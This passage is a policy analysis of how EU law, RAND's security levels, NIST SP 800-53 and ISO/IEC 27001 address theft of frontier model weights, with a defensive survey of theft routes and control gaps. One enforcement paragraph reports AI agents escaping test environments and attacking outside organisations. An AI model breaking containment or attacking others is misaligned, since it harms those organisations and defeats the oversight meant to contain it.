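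The code requires some methods much less strictly than others. Signatories must use confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it, only "as appropriate". They need independent outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and each signatory is the first to judge whether it is.

The timing of the report also weakens the check. A signatory normally sends it by the day of release, but the AI Office can accept an interim version, which can leave out the description of security measures, and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. By then the weights have existed for months and someone may already have stolen them. The Office does receive the provider's general framework earlier, including a high-level account of the security needed at each level of risk.

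### How SL3 entered the drafts and left

The code's final chapter names only two outside technical documents. One is 802.1x, a networking standard that controls which devices can join a network. The chapter lists it among the methods for keeping intruders off company networks, so a signatory must use it or something equally effective. The other is RAND's report on securing model weights. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe how far the safeguards align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance", and gives the RAND report as an example. A signatory could truthfully answer that its safeguards align with none. A recital accepts that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the chapter's provisions, but does not name any.

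Earlier drafts were firmer. The first, from November 2024, asked for comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published a month later, signatories would defend their weights against well-resourced non-state attackers "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters encouraged SL4 or above for companies that expected attacks by states. They also tied particular safeguards to published standards.

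| Document | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND security levels | SL3 for all signatories; SL4 or above encouraged against states | RAND's report is an example of guidance to compare with |
| NIST SP 800-53 | General security, storage and access must be in line with it; six numbered controls for testing and insider threats | Not named |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 | General security must be in line with them | Not named |
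| NIST SP 800-171 and INCITS 359-2004 | Access to weights must be in line with them | Not named |
| NIST SP 800-115 | Security testing must align with one section | Not named |
| A European harmonised standard on cybersecurity | Must be followed if available | Not named |
| 802.1x | Not named | A default method for network access, replaceable by an equivalent |

The second draft would have been awkward to apply. "In line with" leaves open whether a single missing control is a breach. The draft gave no revision number for SP 800-53, so the reference would have changed with each new revision, even though two of the six controls the draft listed exist only in Revision 5. It also cited the 2004 edition of INCITS 359, a standard on granting access according to people's roles, although a 2012 edition had replaced it.

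SL3 probably survived into the third draft, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates to 11 March. An example framework that METR wrote for developers, apparently based on that draft, has a company meet "at least RAND SL3". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), updated in August, draws on the final code instead. If the third draft did include SL3, the benchmark was removed during the last round of comments, between March and July.

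The drafters said they had included SL3 because respondents wanted more concrete measures. They specified a level they believed appropriate and said they expected feedback on it. They did not explain its removal in the chairs' statement published with the final text, which mentions only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in general. The second draft contains an argument that would support removal, but the drafters made it about safety measures such as filtering a model's answers. They preferred to state outcomes because a fixed list of measures might become outdated or even counterproductive. They may have removed the SL3 security requirement for the same reason.

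The code keeps part of SL3 without using the label. Its glossary's description of non-state attackers closely follows RAND's description of the attackers SL3 should stop, including the ten professionals and the budget, which is in euros instead of dollars. Copying the definition instead of citing RAND means that readers do not need a second document and that RAND cannot change a European rule by revising its report. However, the code does not copy RAND's detailed list of what a company at SL3 should have in place, and its Appendix 4 is shorter and more flexible. A company that chose SL3 as its goal would give the AI Office something more definite to test than the code requires.

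No publisher regularly revises the code the way NIST revises SP 800-53. The chairs asked the Commission to schedule regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A signatory's framework must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and the company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months. Because "state of the art" is a vague term, the duty can become stricter as the field advances without a revision to the code, but then no new edition shows when that has happened.

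### The late standards from CEN and CENELEC

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards had been planned for August 2025 and would not be ready until 2026.

The two bodies had admitted the problem in a report to the Commission in September 2024. The Commission later amended its request to set a new deadline, citing the "significant delays" they described and the difficulty of the subject. The Council's timeline puts that deadline at August 2026. The Act's duties were due to start that same month for high-risk AI systems in uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that sell hiring systems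 would have received the standards just as the duties took effect, with no time to prepare. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the bodies' limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for agreement among a large and varied group.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and moved the target to the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the first deadline. After publication, the Commission would still have to review and cite each standard before it could give companies a presumption of conformity.

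By then, the law firm CMS noted, slow progress on standards had prompted suggestions to postpone parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have started the high-risk duties once standards and other support were available, or on set final dates if they were not. The legislature instead adopted fixed dates, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems generally and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Although CEN and CENELEC cannot amend EU law, their missed deadlines helped to delay the high-risk duties by 16 months generally and by 12 months for systems in regulated products.

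The duties on general-purpose models started on time because they had the code to rely on. The code was also late, but it missed the 2 May 2025 deadline in Article 56 by only about ten weeks.

### No requested standard covers stolen weights

The Commission's standardisation request, M/593, and its amendment, M/613, concern high-risk AI systems, and neither covers the duties in Article 55. One of the requested standards deals with cybersecurity, but it is based on Article 15, which is mainly about outsiders tampering with how a high-risk system behaves. Article 15 also mentions confidentiality attacks, so the standard may help address attempts to extract a model. Even so, following it would give no presumption of conformity with Article 55 unless the Commission also cited the standard for that purpose.

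The standards bodies could not easily have started such a project themselves either. On 30 September 2025 their technical board postponed all new proposals not directly linked to M/593 and its amendment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The board tied the end of the pause to the public consultation on the requested standards. A proposal for a European standard on weight security would have had to wait, even though none existed for the most capable models.

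Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver something that does not meet the request or protect fundamental rights well enough. The Commission must also have no reason to expect a citable standard within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications receives the same presumption of conformity as with a standard, and one that does not must justify its own solution as equivalent. Once a standard is cited, the Commission repeals the specifications that overlap with it. In April 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if the delays continued.

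Article 41 also covers the duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission can use it only after requesting a standard for those duties. It has not done so in M/593 or M/613, so no deadline has passed and it cannot use Article 41 for weight security. Separately, Article 56 would have let the Commission issue common rules if the code had not been ready by August 2025 or the AI Office had found it inadequate. Now that the code has been approved, that option is also unavailable, at least while the Commission stands by its assessment.

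The Commission could still request a standard on weight security, but it would wait years for the result if the process took as long as it has for the high-risk standards. The AI Office could act faster by issuing guidance on what a Security Goal should contain. The code's recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in line with such guidance, so the Office could recommend SL3, or a later standard, without reopening the code. Companies that had not signed the code would be harder to reach this way.

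### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

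The European Commission used its investigatory powers under the Act within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, including protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent testing, and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. The requests are binding, and a company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model under Article 92.

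The number of companies that received questions about security is unclear. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients across security and copyright, while Mondaq gives that number for the copyright questions alone. The Commission at first named no recipients, but cash.ch later reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Arab 48, the Commission was still reviewing the answers as of 11 October and had not established any breach.

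The requests followed incidents in which AI models attacked other organisations. In July an OpenAI agent left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. These cases concern containment, which the code covers through sandboxes and by counting AI models as insiders. They do not show how the Commission would treat a company whose weights a foreign intelligence service had copied. The Commission is building secure test environments, according to etailment. These would help it measure what a model can do, but to judge a company's defences against theft, its staff would have to examine the company's networks, data centres and access records.

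Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But withholding a model does not protect its weights, and it is uncertain how far Article 55 applies to a model that its developer never places on the EU market. The code covers development before release, but it is written on the assumption that a release will follow.

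### Outcomes in law, details in standards

The main argument for the European design is that a legislature is good at deciding what the public needs protection from but poor at choosing encryption methods. A duty of "adequate" protection doesn't go out of date, and experts can revise the details without a vote. Companies can also adopt better methods than the experts thought of. The code's recitals encourage this by treating more efficient methods with equal or better security as advances worth adopting widely.

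The design also limits private power more than dynamic incorporation would. CEN and CENELEC write the text, but the Commission decides whether it has legal effect, and companies can decline to follow it. If the standards bodies produce nothing, the duty still applies, so in August 2026 the Commission could question providers about security without any harmonised standard in place. California, by contrast, can only ask whether developers have followed their own frameworks.

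Critics object to who drafts the standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions, concerned the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards. Companies have the staff and technical knowledge to sit on such committees for years, unlike most consumer groups and universities. Companies that would have to comply can therefore shape the text that defines compliance. JTC 21 has a task group to bring in underrepresented participants, and trade unions take part in the work, but this doesn't give them the same resources as companies.

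Efforts to reduce the delay may make that problem worse. Several members of the committee warned that finishing drafts in a small group and cutting stages before publication could undermine consensus, according to CMS. Consensus is the main reason for trusting a private body with the work. The code of practice moved faster because appointed experts drafted it, with comments from around 1,000 participants. Industry also had some influence on the code, since model providers had dedicated workshops, though the chairs planned to invite civil society groups to others.

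Another objection concerns the regulator's capacity. An official with modest training can check a numbered control, but it takes people who could design such defences themselves to judge whether a company's own Security Goal is suitable and whether an unusual safeguard achieves it. The code's chairs asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the Act's whole implementation team to 200, and to change its hiring rules so it could compete for technical experts. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited such experts with higher pay and faster hiring, although it had no regulation to enforce.

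## NIST SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 tested against weight theft

The second draft of the EU code would have required signatories to secure their weights in line with SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, among other documents. The drafters later removed those references. Legislators elsewhere are still likely to consider both standards, because security staff and auditors know them well. But NIST and ISO wrote them for organisations in general, and a law that simply names one of them would require much less of a developer than it appears to.

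### Families, baselines and blanks in SP 800-53

SP 800-53 lists about 1,000 controls in 20 families. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) notes this and calls for a similar catalogue for frontier AI. Each family covers one subject, such as access control (AC), physical protection (PE) or supply chain risk (SR). AC-6, "least privilege", gives each user only the access their work requires. Some controls have enhancements, which add to the basic control and carry a second number. SC-7 covers the boundary between an organisation's network and the outside world. Its tenth enhancement, SC-7(10), requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the network.

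A federal agency chooses its baseline by using the federal standard FIPS 199 to rate the harm a breach of the system could do as low, moderate or high. The agency then tailors the baseline and may drop controls that do not fit, substitute equivalent ones or add others.

NIST left parts of many controls for each organisation to complete. PL-9, as reproduced on cyber.trackr.live, requires an organisation to centrally manage "organization-defined controls and related processes". An organisation could comply by centrally managing a single control.

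The blank in SI-2, the control on fixing software flaws, matters more for weight security. An organisation must install security updates within a period that it sets itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming that it can be exploited at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours now. If those figures are roughly right, a company with a 30-day limit usually installed updates before attackers could exploit the flaws in 2022, but the same limit now leaves it exposed for most of a month while it still complies with SI-2.

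### What a statute would have to settle

SP 800-53 lets an organisation fill in blanks in the controls and tailor them to its needs. This suits a federal agency, which answers to other officials for its choices. If a statute required only compliance with SP 800-53, a private developer would make all these choices itself, starting with the system's impact rating. FIPS 199 bases that rating on harm to the organisation's operations and assets and to individuals. A developer could treat the theft of its weights as a serious commercial loss and rate the system moderate, although most of the danger falls on people outside the company.

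A company that trains frontier models could even cite NIST to support a moderate rating. NIST (2026) assumed that rating for AI systems in an outline of AI-specific controls that it circulated for a workshop in January. The outline covers organisations that use predictive AI, for example to screen job applicants, and NIST asked for comments on the assumption. The outline is weak support for a frontier developer, but a regulator would have little basis for rejecting the argument if the statute left the rating open.

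A law that names the high baseline settles the rating, but the company could still tailor the baseline, choose lenient values for the blanks in its controls, and decide which of its systems the baseline applies to. A fuller draft than those in the first section might read: "A developer shall apply the high baseline of SP 800-53B, Release 5.2.0, to every system that stores or processes its model weights, with the values that the attorney general sets by rule, and may omit a control only with the attorney general's consent."

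That sentence gives the attorney general hundreds of values to set, and most such offices have no staff who could set them. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, has already published versions of NIST's baselines with many of the values filled in. A state could borrow those values, though FedRAMP chose them for government data and could change them.

### A management system and its certificate

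ISO/IEC 27001 is much shorter, at 19 pages according to IEC (2022). It sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation handles its security risks. ISO (2022) describes the requirements as "generic" and applicable to any organisation "regardless of type, size or nature".

An organisation that wants to conform goes through these steps:

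- It decides which parts of its business the system covers, and records that scope.
- It identifies the risks within the scope and judges them by its own criteria, including a criterion for how much risk it will accept.
- It picks controls, which it can design itself or take from any source, and compares them with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one.
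- It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, whether it has implemented them, and why it has left out any from Annex A.
- The managers responsible for each risk approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

Afterwards the organisation has to audit itself at planned intervals, report the results to management and correct failures. A certificate from an outside certification body normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

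ISO/IEC 27001 is strict about process but much looser about results. An organisation cannot claim conformity if it skips any requirement in the main text. But suppose a developer's criteria accept the risk that a foreign intelligence service will steal its weights, on the ground that no affordable defence would stop it. An auditor can check that the company assessed the risk by its own method and that the right manager signed the acceptance, but has little basis in the standard for demanding a different decision. According to its introduction, the standard can be used to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements". California's law likewise holds a developer to its own framework.

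A certificate's scope can matter even more than the criteria. A developer could certify the service it sells to business customers and leave out the computing clusters where it trains new models. The standard requires a company setting its scope to consider how the activities inside it depend on those of other organisations, but does not require the company to include its most valuable asset. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise ISO/IEC 27001 certificates to business customers. To know what those certificates mean for model weights, an outsider would need the scope, to see whether it includes the training clusters, and the Statement of Applicability, which companies usually keep private.

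A law could make a certificate more useful. The standard requires an organisation to determine which outside parties' requirements are relevant to it, and notes that these can include legal requirements. If a statute required the scope to cover every copy of the weights and described the attackers to plan for, the company would have to build both into its management system, and the certification body could check them. If a statute asked only for "a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001", the certificate would show that the company had a process for whatever it chose to include in the scope.

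### Five kinds of theft

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways an attacker could reach model weights, most of which fall into five broad classes. The table shows the main controls relevant to each class. It separates controls in SP 800-53's high baseline from those that are in the catalogue but in none of the three security baselines.

| Kind of theft | In the high baseline | In the catalogue, but in no baseline | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A |
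|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Multi-factor login (IA-2), least privilege (AC-6) | Preventing exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | Authentication information (5.17), access rights (5.18) |
| Insiders | Staff screening (PS-3), separation of duties (AC-5) | Two-person approval (AC-3(2)) | Screening (6.1), segregation of duties (5.3) |
| Suppliers | Supplier reviews (SR-6), component authenticity (SR-11) | Provenance (SR-4) | Supplier relationships and the technology supply chain (5.19 to 5.22) |
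| Physical access | Control of entry (PE-3) | Leakage through electromagnetic signals (PE-19) | The group of physical controls (7) |
| Extraction through the interface | System monitoring (SI-4) | Output filtering (SI-15) | Monitoring activities (8.16) |

NIST's high baseline leaves out two-person approval and the control on exfiltration, probably the two controls in the catalogue that most directly address someone copying weights. A legislature might reasonably believe the baseline is NIST's strictest protection, but a statute that adopted it would have to add these two controls by number.

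**Stolen credentials.** A thief with an employee's password and login device looks like the employee to the system. Multi-factor login makes impersonation harder, and least privilege limits what a stolen account can reach. Encryption of stored files, which the high baseline also requires, does not help when the account has permission to decrypt them. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes firewalls and virtual private networks as often inadequate against compromised credentials. It recommends "zero trust", in which the system checks every user, device and request each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

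If the login succeeds, the developer can still try to notice or slow the copying. SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences at intervals it chooses, but it also lets the organisation choose the method, and methods differ enormously in effect. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief can copy them in less than 15 minutes over a connection that lets out 10 gigabits a second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which leaves time to respond to an alert. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes limits on outgoing bandwidth, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A company with no cap could still argue that it met SC-7(10) by other means.

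To guard against insiders, both documents require staff screening. ISO's version makes the checks proportional to business needs and perceived risk, so a company can decide that ordinary employment checks are enough. Least privilege limits access to what each job requires, but the company defines those requirements. Neither document sets a maximum number of people with access, so if 200 researchers need to read the weights for their daily work, all 200 can have access and the company still complies.

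Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, much as the EU code does. An organisation can apply AC-6, the least-privilege control, to an agent as it would to an employee, and NIST's outline explicitly extends least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines". Under the generic text, a company could overlook agents. Personnel screening, however, has no obvious equivalent for a model.

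Companies that build AI data centres buy equipment from a few vendors and run a lot of open-source software. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework that attackers compromised in December 2022 through a malicious package it depended on. The standards' supplier controls require a company to assess vendors, put security terms into contracts and check that components are genuine. They assume that the buyer can insist on terms or go elsewhere, which buyers of advanced AI chips often cannot do. They also rely heavily on suppliers being honest about what is in their firmware, the low-level software inside a device. Tampered firmware can bypass the operating system and survive a complete reinstallation.

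Locks, guards and visitor records are familiar controls on physical access, and encryption protects a stolen disk. Weights are harder to protect on a running machine, because they have to be decrypted before a processor can use them, and a person who can tamper with the server may be able to read them there. SP 800-53's encryption controls mostly concern stored and transmitted data. Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed, and Guo and Tomlinson recommend it as a defence even against the data centre's operators. This is especially relevant to a developer that rents its computing, since the building and its guards belong to another company. The draft leaves out the site, the building, the power and cooling systems and the personnel, which NIST plans to cover in related work.

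**Extraction through the interface.** A distillation attack collects a model's answers without taking its weights, so a statute about protecting weights may not cover it. Each query can be legitimate on its own, and a paying customer is entitled to the answers, so a company applying ISO/IEC 27001 might conclude that it has lost no confidential information. In NIST SP 800-53, SI-4 requires monitoring, which can help if the company knows what a suspicious pattern of queries looks like. SI-15 requires checks that output matches expected content, but answers collected for distillation would pass. Guo and Tomlinson suggest logging queries with their answers as a first step, and screening prompts before they reach the model. Either would fit within SI-4, but a company could satisfy SI-4 without doing either.

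### The gap analysis of February 2026

The table matches threats to controls but gives little indication of whether the controls work inside a cluster that trains a frontier model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, addressed that problem. It surveyed the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and SP 800-171, a shorter NIST standard for contractors. Each standard makes assumptions about how the network is laid out, where software can inspect and block traffic, and what defenders can see, and the report tried to determine where those assumptions fail. To keep the problem manageable, it considered only a data centre that has one owner and one user and trains frontier models.

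Its main finding is that the common standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context". It lists six gaps:

- Conventional defences watch the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. During training most traffic moves between machines inside it, in such volumes that dividing the network into segments and inspecting the data become less useful.
- Administrators manage the machines through separate controllers and software. An intruder who takes over this management layer can spread across the whole cluster.
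- Accelerators (the specialised chips that do the training), network cards and switches all add firmware that the operator has to trust, and the small number of vendors leaves buyers with little bargaining power.
- Training software regularly saves checkpoints, so that a long run can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards say too little about who may reach it and how to detect tampering.
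- Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with the speed of a training network. Stopping a run to investigate an alert also wastes expensive computing time, which makes the decision harder.
- Against states, an operator has to consider physical attacks, the systems that run power and cooling, and the signals that equipment emits. Data centre standards rarely include sufficient protection against such emissions outside classified facilities.

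A company can follow SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001 and still leave checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, poorly protected. Both standards tell organisations to protect important information. If a company's inventory lists "the model" as the important item, it may apply its strongest controls to the finished file and keep hundreds of checkpoints in ordinary storage. A 90%-complete model could be nearly as useful to a thief. The foundation recommends that operators define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data and treat the places that store checkpoints as highly privileged systems.

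It recommends building on the high baseline in SP 800-53B rather than starting again. It suggests recording where the accelerator network needs substitute controls, then developing the result into an overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalogue to a particular use. It also calls for a shared vocabulary of AI incidents, such as weight theft and checkpoint tampering, with a response plan for each.

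The analysis compares documents with a typical architecture, and the foundation did not report testing the controls on a working cluster. The case it examines also leaves out clusters shared by several companies and models that answer queries from the public, both of which matter for theft. Still, Guo and Tomlinson reached a similar conclusion five months later by comparing AI data centres with scientific supercomputers. They found a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data centres. Their draft includes shared clusters and interfaces, so each analysis covers some of what the other omits.

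The finding complicates the strict draft above. A law that required the full high baseline would make developers apply some controls that may be impractical at the speed of a training network, such as inspection of internal traffic. Developers would request exemptions from the first day, and the attorney general would need engineers to judge them. A more permissive law would let companies make these adjustments themselves, but they could also make adjustments that are merely convenient.

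### The case for ordinary controls

Another view is that the unusual features of AI clusters are a distraction while developers still get ordinary security wrong. On this view, the generic controls are a necessary base, and many breaches happen because someone neglected them. The foundation agrees that the base is necessary, calling many of the existing control families foundational. NIST's outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline and adds only what AI requires.

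Recent incidents at Anthropic support the second half, as far as they go. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three:

- In March 2026 a misconfigured content management system made information about Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, public before Anthropic intended.
- Later that month Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its Claude Code application.
- In April an unauthorised group of users reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself, through access that belonged to a third-party contractor, on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of the model.

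None of these required a novel attack on an AI system. For the March incidents, SP 800-53 has controls on configuration settings (CM-6) and on reviewing what an organisation makes public (AC-22). For the contractor, the relevant controls include least privilege, supplier reviews, and the entries in ISO's Annex A on supplier agreements and on reviewing and removing access rights. Under these controls, Anthropic would have had to limit the contractor's account to what the work needed, monitor its use, and withdraw it when it was no longer needed.

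The essay presents the contractor case as a reported breach but does not explain how the group obtained access or which safeguards were in place, so readers cannot tell which control failed or whether one was missing. It also does not claim that anyone copied the weights. An intruder using someone else's account can use the model only until the company closes the account, whereas a stolen copy is permanent. The same weakness could lead to theft if a contractor's access extended to the systems that store the weights.

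Public incidents are also a biased sample. Misconfigured websites tend to come to light, while a skilled intelligence service that copied a model would try to leave no trace. A record full of ordinary mistakes could mean that they are the main problem, but it could equally mean that better attacks go unnoticed. The two positions mostly differ about which attacker a law should plan for. Generic controls, fully applied, would probably stop many criminals and careless insiders. The foundation's six gaps matter most against states, but a developer that closed them all and left a contractor's account open would still be easy to steal from.

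Guidance on limiting contractors' accounts already existed, and Anthropic's own policy listed SP 800-53 among the documents it would align with where appropriate. A statute that named the same document would add something only if an auditor or regulator then checked the accounts.

### How often the documents change

NIST published Revision 4 of SP 800-53 in April 2013, according to IT Law Wiki's *NIST Special Publication 800-53*, and Revision 5 more than seven years later, in September 2020, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST has since announced a faster schedule, with a new revision every two years and at most two minor releases a year, according to its *SP 800-53 Public Comment Site*. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a status page last updated on 24 July 2026, still lists Release 5.2.0 of August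 2025 as the newest version. Either the schedule has slipped or NIST has seen no need for a new revision.

That release shows how fast NIST can act when ordered to. An executive order of June 2025 told it to improve the guidance on software updates and patches. NIST issued a draft on 22 July, took comments for two weeks and published the final text on 27 August, just ahead of its 2 September deadline, according to Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security*. A similar order about weight theft could presumably produce controls as quickly, though two weeks gives outsiders little time to find mistakes in them.

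The release also shows the problem with citing the catalogue only as "Revision 5". NIST calls it a minor release, so the catalogue is still "Revision 5", but it contains three controls or enhancements that were not in the 2020 text. A statute that cited only "Revision 5" would leave a court to decide whether that meant the catalogue as it stood when the statute passed or as NIST has since amended it. Giving the release number and date avoids the question. This release would not have affected a law that named only the baselines, because NIST (2025) left them unchanged.

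ISO and IEC update their standard more slowly. The second edition of ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2013 and the third from October 2022. The only amendment since then, published in February 2024, concerns climate action (ISO, 2024). According to *ISO 27001:2022 Published*, a notice from the certification company Amtivo, companies certified under the 2013 edition had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new one. So for three years, a certificate under either edition could have satisfied a law that required "a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001" without naming the edition.

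Slow revision does little harm to a control such as least privilege, which is as sound now as it was in 2013. It does more harm to Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, which companies use to check for controls they may have forgotten, because controls against a new kind of theft will not appear there for years. In SP 800-53, the parts that go out of date fastest are the values that fill the blanks in its controls, such as the time allowed for installing an update, and NIST does not set most of them. A statute that leaves these values to the developer depends on the developer to tighten them.

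A legislature that adopted only the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 would still adopt any future changes a private committee made to the meaning of its terms. The 2022 edition takes its definitions from another standard, ISO/IEC 27000, and cites it without a date. Under ISO's rule, an undated reference means the latest edition, including any amendments.

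## AI-specific security standards from RAND, the SL5 Task Force and NIST

SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 let each company decide which attackers to plan for. RAND, the SL5 Task Force and NIST have worked on documents that would specify those attackers for AI developers. RAND defined five security levels in a 2024 research report. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the AI companies, published a preliminary standard for the highest level in March 2026. NIST announced a series of AI overlays for SP 800-53 in 2025, but by December 2026 it had published only an outline of one of them. Lawmakers who want to cite AI-specific security rules therefore have no finished standard from any of the three.

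### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and searched public records of past attacks. It compiled a list of 38 ways attackers could obtain model weights, from password guessing and bribery to intercepting a computer's electromagnetic emissions and taking over the site by military force. For most of them, it found a real attack in which the method had worked. It included a few others because several experts vouched for secret cases, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to become practical.

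The researchers also divided attackers into five grades by their money, staff, skills and existing access. For each route, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each grade of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest grades but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

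Each security level is the protection that should stop the attacker with the same number. For each level, RAND wrote a "benchmark" listing the minimum safeguards a system at that level should have. RAND generally put a safeguard in the lowest level whose attacker could use the route it blocks, and each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. The benchmarks also refer to other organisations' documents, including a CISA scale for "zero trust" security, SP 800-171, FedRAMP's high baseline, the Pentagon's certification scheme for its suppliers (CMMC), and SLSA, a set of levels for software supply chain security.

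| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the benchmark's measures | Outside documents in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, least privilege, commercial security products | CISA's zero trust scale, "Traditional" |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | CISA's scale, "Initial"; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
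| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent security layers | CISA's scale, "Advanced"; SP 800-171 or equivalent; CMMC Level 3 in future |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, four independent layers | CISA's scale, "Optimal"; FedRAMP High; SLSA Level 3 |
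| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

A statute that required SL3 would therefore also require SP 800-171. Even if the statute fixed the edition of the RAND report, it would leave open which revision of SP 800-171 applied, since the SL3 benchmark names it without a revision number. The benchmark also refers to future requirements under the Pentagon scheme, so a company could not have known in 2024 exactly what it would have to do.

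RAND's report describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says they should inform security teams' decisions without overriding them. RAND expects corrections over time. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls the benchmarks "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

The report contains a good argument for using levels in policy. Companies that set their own goals, as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework now lets them, can have very different ideas of what strong security requires. Shared levels would at least give regulators and companies a common definition.

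### Enforcing a level defined by its attacker

If a statute said that a developer "shall protect its model weights at SL3", a court could read this as a duty either to implement the measures in the SL3 benchmark or to be able to stop the kinds of attackers used to define SL3.

An inspector cannot directly observe whether a company would stop an attacker. A record without thefts proves little, because the most capable intruders often stay hidden for years, and RAND's government interviewees said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. The definition also depends on probability, since an SL3 system is one that can "likely thwart" its attackers. If a system stops nine in ten operations, the chance that it stops all of ten independent ones is about 35%. A statute would have to specify how many attempts the developer must be able to withstand.

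After a theft, the state would also have to establish who did it. A theft by amateurs would be strong evidence that the company had fallen short of SL3, but a theft in a top-priority operation by a major power would not, because SL3 is not designed to stop one. Skilled thieves try to hide their identity, so the most serious cases would be the hardest for prosecutors to classify.

A regulator could instead hire testers to play the attacker. A company with revenue above $500 million could pay for a test on the scale of RAND's third grade of attacker, which has a budget of up to €1 million in the EU code's version. The testers could start with an ordinary employee's account to imitate an insider. The company would plainly have failed if they reached the weights, but if they did not, the regulator would know only that one team had not succeeded. Nobody will run a test on the scale of RAND's fifth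 grade, which has a budget of up to $1 billion.

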